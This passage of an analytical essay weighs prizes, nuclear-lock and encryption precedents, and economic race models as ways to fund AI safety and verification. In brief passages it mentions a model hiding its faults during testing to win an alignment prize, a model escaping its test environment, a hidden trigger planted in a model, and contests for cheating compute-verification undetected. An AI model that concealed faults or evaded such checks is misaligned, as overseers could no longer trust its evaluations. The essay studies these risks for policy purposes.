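| A pays the whole prize | A loses $400m, B gains $600m | A gains $500m, B gains $600m |
| They split the prize | Each gains $100m | A gains $1bn, B gains $100m |

In the first case neither state pays alone, although together they would gain $200 million. In the second, A pays regardless of what B does. Britain was in roughly A's position in 1714. Every seafaring rival could use a better way to navigate, but Britain had so many ships that the reward was worth offering anyway.

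Each state in the first case still loses by funding a prize alone, even though a sponsor pays nothing if nobody solves the problem. A 50% chance of success, for example, halves both the expected cost and the expected benefit.

Rivalry makes sponsorship less likely. If A treats half of B's gain as its own loss, its $500 million gain in the second case shrinks to $200 million. But A might expect its own companies to win and to export the result. An export industry worth another $500 million would turn A's $400 million loss in the first case into a $100 million gain. China subsidised solar panels for this reason. The approach works only for safety tools that someone will buy.

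Two rival states, neither willing to fund a $1 billion prize alone, could each deposit $500 million with a body such as the World Bank, to be refunded if the other did not deposit its half. Neither would gain by staying out, because the prize would then not be funded. This would be a modest agreement. It would need no inspectors, and neither state could break its commitment once both had deposited the money.

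### From a solution to its use

Harrison's watch worked, but the first copy cost about £450, and most British navy ships did not carry such a clock until well into the nineteenth century. Knowledge of the design spread faster than the clocks themselves. The Board published a description of the watch in 1767, and French makers were soon building their own versions.

Vaccines show the same gap. In 2018, eight years into the scheme, fewer than half the children in eligible countries were getting the full course. India, the largest of those countries, began vaccinating only in 2017, at first in a handful of states.

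A purchase guarantee encourages adoption better than a prize because it pays for doses that someone orders. A sponsor could treat AI safety the same way and pay for each data centre that installs a monitoring system, instead of paying once for the best monitor. This would address failures like the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI left available monitoring unused. Unlike a vaccination, however, a monitor can be switched off after the payment arrives, so the sponsor would have to keep paying and keep checking that it is running.

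### What an AI prize could ask for

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. It offered $29.5 million in total to teams that built AI systems able to find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used programs, so they knew the right answers and could score entries easily.

In the August 2025 final, the systems of seven teams found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta, a group from several universities and Samsung, won the $4 million first prize. DARPA had the finalists release their systems for anyone to use and offered another $1.4 million to help deploy them in critical infrastructure.

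The contest met every condition for a good prize, and a rival state can download the results. But the sponsor wanted this protection for its own hospitals and water systems, so the case shows little about safety work that mainly helps others. The contest's lasting effect is also hard to judge, because AI companies were getting better at the same task for commercial reasons. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model was much better at finding flaws than earlier models, although no one had offered a prize for that improvement.

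Delaney sorts other AI safety problems by how well a prize would suit them. The best fit is technology for checking how a rival uses its computing power, because engineers can specify in detail what a device must do. One proposal is to convert data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. A sponsor could reward a working prototype, or promise to buy a set number of conversion devices as their first customer.

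Prizes and purchase guarantees suit alignment badly because nobody can yet write down a test that only an aligned system would pass. A sponsor that tried would get entries built to pass the test, and a model that hid its faults during testing might win. Delaney considers a prize worth billions that pays out only when a varied panel of experts agrees that the problem is solved, but expects many small advances and no single point at which that happens. Such a panel would also face the same difficulty as the Board of Longitude, since many of the best-qualified judges work for companies or favour particular methods.

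Some AI safety problems are only partly suited to prizes. For AI control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do, a contest could offer a prize for a weak model that reliably catches a stronger one misbehaving. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a trigger hidden in a model. But researchers' preferred methods change so fast that a narrowly defined prize could be out of date within a year.

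Delaney also argues that prizes suit donors whose investments are growing quickly, because they can pay later out of larger fortunes. A reader objected that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the researcher. If both expect to double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to the researcher than £1 million today. A proposal from the same exchange would reward whoever had most helped things go well in each year from 2027. Ten successive juries would judge each of ten years and award $10 million every time, for a total of $1 billion. This avoids defining success in advance, but researchers would have to guess what juries a decade away will value.

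Delaney posted the essay on a forum as OscarD, where one reader, Austin, preferred purchase commitments to essay prizes. He thought a large prize mattered less than chasing up entrants and giving them fast feedback. In his experience, modest book review contests had found more talent than some very well-paid essay prizes. He also proposed an annual "Nobel prize" for AI safety in which the honour would matter more than the cash. Another reader, Chris Leong, replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige. The farm machinery medals support Austin's view, but competing for a medal costs little if the work pays for itself, and verification research needs expensive hardware.

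### A contest in cheating

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a way to provide that hardware. Its plan would set up a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to develop verification technology, a field in which barely 50 people work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests AI models, would lead the prize contests, and philanthropists would pay for them.

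Some of the prizes would be small and quick to launch. One might reward a method for using a data centre's power draw and temperature to tell whether it is training a model or running one. This seems easy when the operator is honest, so IFP wants methods that still work when the operator tries to disguise the activity. Another might reward faster zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing anything else. These proofs currently slow computing far too much for use with the largest models. ZPrize, an earlier industry contest, paid out over $4 million and made such proofs 2.3 to 11.3 times faster on average, depending on the category.

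IFP's larger contest would give each team a small data centre, drawing less than a megawatt. The teams would make mock agreements with one another, such as a promise to run models but not train them, and then try to break them. Separate prizes would go to teams that cheated without getting caught and to teams that proved someone else had cheated. The contest would therefore test devices against opponents trying to defeat them, which the fixed tests used for most prizes can't do. IFP admits that no contest would match the efforts of a real intelligence service, which could also blackmail an employee.

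The harder problem is getting a rival to trust the winning technology. IFP concedes that American involvement might lower foreign governments' confidence in it, but judges speed more important than getting other countries to join. That seems a mistake here, because China gains nothing from a meter it suspects of being an American spying device. A verification prize that leaves out Chinese engineers may solve the technical problem and still produce something unusable. The law IFP cites as authority for such contests also limits prizes to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, though a privately run prize could avoid that limit.

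### The prizes on offer

Sponsors have committed only small sums so far. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offered $250,000 in 2024 for better ways to measure safety. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), Harms, who manages a small research fund, announced $48,000 for work on AI systems that accept correction, following $27,000 in July, and planned to award more than $60,000 in December. He chose the winners alone and paid for research they had already done. This avoids defining the target in advance, but it can encourage new work only if researchers come to expect such prizes regularly, as Harms hopes they will.

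The most ambitious prize since IFP's plan rewards behaviour rather than an invention. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a non-profit called SFC offered between $5 million and $20 million for getting leading AI companies to help inspect one another's safety before they release models. The investor Jaan Tallinn is putting up the first $5 million and will add up to $5 million more, giving one dollar for every two from other donors.

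An independent auditor would organise each inspection and hire a competing company to supply experts and computing power. The company under inspection would have to consent. The inspectors would look for dangers such as a model escaping its test environment.

A competitor's engineers know where to look and have a reason to look hard. But they may also learn trade secrets, which gives companies a strong motive to refuse, and $20 million is trivial to a company that spends billions on computing, so most of the incentive would have to come from reputation. A company that agreed could advertise it, and its rivals would have to explain why they had not. That pressure is likely to be stronger among American companies, which compete for the same customers and recruits, than between American and Chinese companies.

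## Nuclear weapon locks and encryption: protection that rivals adopted without a treaty

A government does not need rewards or penalties to install a safety device that mainly protects its own country. Coded locks on nuclear weapons and public encryption standards both spread largely for this reason, and rivals ended up with similar protection without a treaty. The leading country's decision to let its rivals learn how to do the same is harder to explain.

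### Locks on nuclear weapons

By the early 1960s the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some mounted on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 found that a single young American sentry with a rifle might be the only safeguard against an allied pilot launching a nuclear strike. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allies until there were plans to fit them with locks. American officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

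The lock, called a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that senior commanders control. Some later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes. A thief or a mutinous officer who got hold of a bomb might therefore be unable to set it off. The lock cannot stop a president from ordering a launch by mistake. In June 1962 the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) set out a crash programme to fit locks to American weapons in Europe.

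That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, which gave Soviet officials a chance to learn of them. The Cuban missile crisis had ended less than two months earlier. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. The locks would not make Soviet missiles more powerful or accurate.

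Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want locks, since they distrusted their generals and had used the KGB, the security service, to guard warheads. Soviet engineers later fitted locking devices, though it is unclear how much the American speech influenced that decision.

Self-interest did not lead governments to lock every weapon. The US Navy left locks off its submarine missiles and relied on several officers having to act together. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that in the 1970s the air force set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force denied this. Until 1998, British crews could arm some of their nuclear bombs with a key like that of a bicycle lock. Each government installed the protection it thought it needed, and no outsider could check whether the locks were in use.

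### When a rival's engineers need more than the idea

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that whether the United States helped other countries make their nuclear weapons safer depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) applies his findings to AI, where sharing complex safety methods could likewise expose sensitive information.

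A basic lock is simple enough that McNaughton could describe it without a drawing. More advanced safety devices are part of the warhead, so engineers who want help with them have to discuss how their warhead works. The country giving help may reveal its own designs or improve its rival's weapons. The country receiving it may expose a weakness or install something that its rival can exploit.

American and Russian scientists managed this kind of cooperation in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, their weapons laboratories worked together to protect plutonium and uranium from theft, and scientists visited laboratories that had once been secret. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, helped start the work.

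American laboratories began a similar exchange with China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to the field and was eager to learn. But in 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchange ended. The two governments later cooperated on guarding nuclear material and in 2016 opened a training centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit, says strategic competition has since derailed official contact, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

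After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons, mostly on equipment and training. It did not supply locks. American officials worried that supplying them would break the rules against assisting other countries' nuclear weapons programmes, and Pakistani officials feared the locks would contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their arsenal. Pakistan says it has since developed its own locks.

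Ding's explanation fits these cases, but there are only a few of them, and political relations changed along with trust. Relations between Washington and Beijing were worsening in 1999 for several reasons, so the exchange might have ended even if the technology had been simple. The Soviet case is better evidence, because the idea reached the Soviets at one of the worst moments of the Cold War.

### Contests that anyone can enter

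Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1970s the US government adopted a cipher from IBM that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had secretly reviewed and altered. Many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. They eventually learned that the changes had made the cipher more resistant to one kind of attack. But its keys were too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours.

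By then the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency responsible for such standards, had decided to choose a replacement publicly. In 1997 it invited designs from anywhere in the world. Researchers from 12 countries took part, and NIST asked everyone to try to break the entries. In 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year. In 2003 the US government approved this Belgian design for protecting its own top-secret information.

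NIST began a second contest in 2016, because a large enough quantum computer could break the methods that computers use to agree on keys and prove their identity. NIST received 82 entries, and people from about 25 countries had worked on them. A third contest, for more digital signatures, is still running. (A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it.)

| Contest | Entries | First round | Second round | Third round | Outcome |
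|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 1997–2001 | 21 | 15 | 5 | – | 1 standard |
| Quantum-resistant encryption and signatures, from 2016 | 82 | 69 | 26 | 15 | 5 methods chosen, 3 of them standardised in 2024 |
| Additional signatures, from 2022 | 50 | 40 | 14 | 9 | Undecided |

NIST published three standards in August 2024, one that lets two computers agree on a secret key and two for signatures. In 2025 it chose a backup method for agreeing on keys that rests on different mathematics. NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* said the final standard for this method would take about two years. The 2024 standards have already become the main reference for the rest of the world, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026), and companies such as Google and Cloudflare support them.

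Chinese researchers also took part. Yuchen Wang notes in *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* that a team largely from the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached the second round of the 2016 contest. He credits the cryptographer Jintai Ding, of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, as a co-inventor of the key-agreement standard.

### Why attackers are the judges

Nobody can prove that a practical cipher is unbreakable. The best evidence of its security is that many capable people have tried and failed to break it, so the contests publish every design in full and rely on competitors to attack it. In 2022, researchers took about an hour on a single computer to break SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds.

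HAWK, a signature method from a mostly European team, failed in the same way in July 2026. It started with a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and disguised it with a transformation. To forge a signature, an attacker had to undo the disguise. The researchers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain extra symmetry in the lattice would shrink the problem to roughly half as many dimensions, but they had not found a symmetry that worked against HAWK.

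Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the supervising researcher was not an expert in lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version, which the designers had published as a target, from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this takes under four hours on a 96-core server. For the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to carry out.

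The designers could have restored HAWK's security by doubling the size of its keys. But NIST wanted any new lattice signature to clearly outperform those it had already chosen or be substantially more secure, according to slides published by the PKI Consortium, *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). Larger keys would have made HAWK uncompetitive, so its team withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

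The AI's part is easy to overstate. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Still, HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review, and NIST had advanced it to the third only in May. The contest had kept HAWK out of use until someone found the flaw.

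The model also made an attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. This version uses seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. The attack is still impossible in practice, and the full cipher is unbroken. The model took about a week to find the improvement, and two people then spent nearly a month checking it. Future contests may produce more attacks than reviewers can check.

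Public attack is a fair test only if the people who find flaws report them. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government. An intelligence agency that found a flaw in a cipher its rivals were using would have good reason to keep it secret. A contest reduces this risk by giving academics in many countries a reason to find the flaw first and publish it.

### The suspected back door and China's own programme

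In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The NSA had supplied certain constants in the generator, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose those constants could have kept a secret that made the output predictable.

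In 2013 the New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then told people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA has never confirmed that the generator had a back door. In 2015 the American company Juniper Networks found that intruders had tampered with its firewalls, and researchers found that they had replaced one of the constants in Juniper's version of the generator. People other than those who introduced a weakness of this kind can end up exploiting it.

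Dual_EC_DRBG did not come from an open contest, but it damaged trust in the agency that ran such contests. In February 2025 a Chinese government body, the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards, announced its own programme to choose quantum-resistant encryption. Experts cited in The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* linked the decision to fear of American back doors and a wish for technological self-reliance. China already had its own ciphers, so it might have started the programme even without Dual_EC_DRBG.

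The programme copies much of NIST's method. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026) invites entries from around the world, encourages international teams and promises public review and a status report after each round. Entries for two of its three categories closed in June 2026. The Quantum Insider's *China Expects Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* (2026) says finance and energy will switch first. Chinese researchers favour lattices with less mathematical structure, which gives an attacker less to exploit but usually makes keys larger.

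Guilin Wang (2025) posted news of the Chinese call on NIST's mailing list. John Mattsson, another cryptographer on the list, asked whether China would publish the comments it received, as NIST does, because he normally submits only public comments. Publication matters because outsiders will trust a Chinese standard only if they can see how it withstood attack.

If both sets of standards are sound, a Chinese bank and an American bank will each be well protected. The split makes secure communication between them less convenient, because their computers need a common method, and it divides the experts who look for flaws.

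### Why a treaty was unnecessary

The ten-country example shows how encryption differs from most safety measures. In that example, a technology cost its adopter 2.9 and gave every country a benefit of 1, so no country adopted it alone. Suppose a cipher costs the same but gives its adopter a benefit of 5 and every other country 1. Each country then gains 2.1 by adopting it, whatever the others do. It has no reason to free ride, because staying out would leave its own secrets exposed.

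This explains why countries adopt the protection, but not why the leader shares it. With locks, the leader gained from its rival's safety and gave away no military advantage. The leader has less reason to share encryption, because a rival with good encryption is harder to spy on. For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. It relaxed most of those rules in 2000, after American software companies had complained for years that foreign competitors were selling products they were not allowed to export. If the suspicions about Dual_EC_DRBG are right, the United States was trying to give the world a standard while keeping its ability to spy.

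### Which AI safety work is similar?

Protecting a model's weights from theft is the closest AI parallel to nuclear weapon locks. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to develop it. A company that guards its weights protects its investment and helps its government keep a technological lead. If American and Chinese companies both do this, criminals have fewer places to steal from, which makes both countries safer.

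But a company counts only its own losses, and a stolen model could do far more damage to others, so the company will spend less on security than would be best for society. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their weights, so they have no need to protect them from theft. Governments also have mixed motives, as they did with encryption. Washington might want Chinese companies' security to stop criminals but not American spies.

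Locks on military AI would also serve the state that installed them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI". One version might keep an armed drone from firing until an officer entered a code. Generals don't want weapons that a hacker or a software fault can launch. One government could also describe the principle to another without revealing how its drones work. But a commander who expects to lose a fight by waiting five seconds for a code may want the lock removed.

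It is less clear whether rivals would share methods of alignment, or making AI do what its operators intend. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that safety research is separate from performance research, so companies can publish the first and withhold the second. This works for its examples, which are tests of models and tools for tracing where content came from, but less well for alignment. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it also helped turn raw language models into products like ChatGPT.

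RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a more cautious lesson from the nuclear locks. It suggests that the United States may again want to help a competitor improve safety out of self-interest, but that technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable. It therefore considers cooperation on risk management procedures or incident reporting safer.

AI safety tests could rely on public attack, as the encryption contests did, but AI is harder to test this way. Cryptographers agree on what it means to break a cipher, and a standard cipher design stays the same for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, and people disagree about what counts as a safe one, so standards bodies in the EU, the United States and China have no equally clear test. Publishing a flaw in a candidate cipher also harms nobody, while publishing a way around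 the safeguards of a model already in use may help criminals until the developer fixes it.

Among AI safety measures, safeguards against misuse are the least like nuclear weapon locks and encryption, because they mostly protect people who are not the developer's customers. A company may still want them to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

Loss of control over an AI system is harder to classify, because the country that built the system could be among the first victims. If its leaders expected that, self-interest might be enough to make them adopt safeguards, as it was for Kennedy. But they would have to believe in a danger that nobody has yet experienced, while Kennedy's officials could picture a particular pilot on a particular runway. The locks those officials ordered also left the United States with as many weapons as before, whereas delaying a powerful model until it is safe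 could mean giving up a lead.

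## AI companies: does competition raise or lower safety spending?

Much AI safety work happens inside a few companies that compete for customers, and competition can both raise and lower their spending on it. Customers may choose the more reliable model, so a company that neglects safety can lose business. But the first company to build a much more powerful system may take most of the market, while everyone shares the risk of an accident. A company that slows down to be careful can therefore lose business too.

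### Safety that customers pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such errors rarer, but each additional batch of training data helps less than the last.

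Suppose there are two agencies, each earning $4 million a year, and that $1 million of safety training would cut an agency's cost of serving a customer by a tenth, because it would have fewer errors to put right. If their services are moderately similar and their costs start at half the highest price anyone would pay, Tsoy's formulas give these profits, in millions of dollars:

| | Neither pays for training | Only A pays | Both pay |
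|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 4.00 | 4.14 | 3.84 |
| Agency B | 4.00 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

Firm A spends on safety because doing so lowers its costs, which lets it take business from firm B. Firm B then spends on safety to win some of that business back. Both end up slightly poorer than if neither had spent the money, but their customers get a better service. Tsoy finds that competition between such firms generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profits.

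The supplier has a weaker incentive because it negotiates a fee with each firm and so receives only part of the value its safety work creates. It may therefore spend too little. A legal minimum raises safety in the model, but a very strict one could cut profits enough to drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main version of the model has only one supplier, so it does not cover competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurer, also distinguishes between kinds of harm. It argues that markets discipline companies much better over accidents that hurt their customers than over those that hurt outsiders.

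### The reward for arriving first

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

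Once the number of companies passes a certain point, they keep racing to develop AGI even though each expects AGI to hurt it more than help it. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

How subsidising AI companies or restricting their computing power affects safety therefore depends on how many companies are competing. Extra resources per company always speed up the race. When there are few companies, extra resources can also make the race safer, because each company can spend more on both speed and safety. Above the critical number of companies, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

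### Gan's model of three racing companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much difference the race might make. The paper models three companies during a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety gets 5 per cent, and each company chooses a fixed share for capability research.

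At a research share of 50 per cent, the period takes 18 months. Progress speeds up during that time because computing doubles every six months and better models help with the research. Halving the research share lengthens the period only to about 22 months, because a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The first part of the model is the hazard, the monthly risk of a catastrophe that destroys all three companies:

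hazard = (risk of running a model this capable + risk of training a stronger one × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S, the stock of safety knowledge, grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the risk at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Going slower leaves more time to learn before each stage, but it also means running a dangerous model for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning lowers the risk much more than the longer exposure raises it. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure.

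The second part is a contest in which half of the industry's value goes to a single winner at the end of the period. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5. A company that is a year ahead of both its rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

A company that arrives a month sooner gets its money earlier, which adds 0.25 per cent to its expected earnings, and has better odds of winning, which adds another 2.5 per cent. It weighs this gain against the extra danger from its own systems, which account for only a third of the industry's total. It therefore keeps speeding up until a month's delay by all three companies would improve everyone's chance of survival by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

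This calculation changes if a rule sets the same research share for all three companies. Speeding up together improves nobody's odds of winning, and the companies jointly bear the whole risk. They therefore slow down until another month's delay would improve their chance of survival by only 0.25 per cent.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
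| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, if speed did not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay the end by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

One careful company reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If it alone cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments, and also expect rivals to slow down when a company convincingly promises caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to small changes by slowing down if the winner's share of the industry's value is large enough, and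 by speeding up if it is smaller.

### What a bigger safety budget buys

Gan also calculates the risk if every company has to spend more on safety but can still choose its own speed. Raising the safety share to 25 per cent, five times the baseline, lowers the risk only from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 per cent.

The first figure is probably too pessimistic. The racing companies respond to the safety requirement by putting the remaining 75 per cent of their computing into capability research. This leaves none for customers, but they lose no revenue in the model because it excludes revenue from customers during the period. A real company that stopped serving its customers would soon run out of money.

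Better safety research has a more believable side effect: companies would race a little faster because speed had become less dangerous. If the same spending produced 25 per cent more safety knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 per cent once the companies sped up. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster racing cancelled between a quarter and a third of the gain. In Buchner and Carraro's climate simulation, a similar side effect cancelled all of it. In Gan's model, a prize for better safety methods would still be worth paying.

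### What Gan's figures cannot show

The 75 per cent risk and the 18 months are not Gan's findings. They come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are its judgments. Gan repeated the exercise with an assumed risk of 25 per cent:

| | Assumed risk of 75% | Assumed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when companies race | 75% | 25% |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
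| Share of the gap that the contest explains | 65% | 44% |

The share of the gap attributed to the contest is an average, because the figure depends on which cause is removed first. At the higher risk, removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap. If each company already counted the whole risk that its own research creates, removing the contest would close only the remaining 39 per cent.

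Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, and set how strongly speed affects the prize to produce that result. The model therefore cannot test whether the contest causes the spending. If the assumed risk of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no effect of speed on the prize, however strong or weak, produces the 50 per cent figure. In surveys, AI researchers typically estimate the risk of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates cover all possible futures and a full-speed race should be more dangerous than the average one.

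The common rule is extreme, since a research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt. The companies in Gan's model accept it because they lose little by waiting and the danger is assumed to end when the period does. If the delay is limited to one year, which governments might find easier to imagine, the risk is still 47 per cent. The part of the argument that still holds is that a company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its lead but bears only part of the danger.

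Gan finds that companies would also lose that incentive if every one of them published all its capability research immediately. None could get ahead, so each would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies keep some work private and publish late, and immediate publication would also give foreign rivals their findings.

### When rivals can see each other

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed once and never react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than capabilities can, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company's capabilities get ahead of safety research.

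Suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 2 per cent, and the same progress by its rival lowers them by 1 per cent. Suppose also that safety research moves at half of full speed. Each month, a company that races makes half a month more progress than one that keeps pace with safety research. This extra progress raises its profits by 1 per cent if it races alone and by 0.5 per cent if both companies race.

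If letting AI capabilities get ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster of less than 0.5 per cent a month, two competing companies cannot sustain a slow pace, because either would do better by racing. Above 1 per cent, a company does better to slow down for a while even if its rival won't, so an endless race is not stable. Between 0.5 and 1 per cent, both racing and pacing are stable. The companies would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if it expects the other to keep racing. This is the same kind of trap as the tipping point in the ten-country example. Overall, the results give some support to the idea that rivals could restrain themselves without a government.

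Pacing is harder to sustain because companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a company could race in secret for months. With the same numbers, and if companies discount future profits by 2 per cent a month, a monthly risk of 0.55 per cent would support pacing only if models stayed hidden for less than about seven months. At 0.75 per cent, the limit is about three and a half years. The numbers are invented, but they show that pacing depends heavily on how dangerous companies believe the race to be. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the time models stay hidden by letting outside evaluators track their internal research.

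Whether companies stop racing also depends on trust. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies in which stopping is permanent and each suspects that the other might never stop. In the model, they race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but two sensible companies almost certainly stop if it is high.

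When trust is moderate, faster detection can make things worse, because each company would rather wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe again only if detection gets even faster.

### A race between people

Clean experiments on real companies are rare, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a racing game, described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired players online and told them that each represented a technology company. In every round a player chose "safe", which moved the company forward one step, or "unsafe", which moved it one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2.

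Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, but they could make the winner lose all earnings from the game. A winner who had chosen "unsafe" every time faced the maximum chance of this loss, and one who had done so half the time faced half that chance. The maximum differed between groups. The figures below cover 338 players and exclude the first round.

| Maximum chance of losing everything | Players | Unsafe choices |
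|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that willingness to gamble would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction was correct. They then searched the data for other patterns, but patterns found this way are weaker evidence.

The clearest pattern was imitation. Players whose opponent had just chosen "unsafe" had roughly double the odds of choosing it themselves. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen "safe", those who were behind took more risks, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis and not significant in the other.

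The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Players also endangered only themselves when they took risks, whereas an AI accident could hurt everyone. But if people copy a rival's recklessness, they may also copy its caution, and one AI company has built its strategy on the hope that rivals will do so.

### Do companies copy each other's safety policies?

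One of Anthropic's stated company values is to start a "race to the top on safety". It aims to set a standard that customers, employees and governments then expect its rivals to meet. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which named dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause if a model developed one of these abilities before the matching safeguards were ready.

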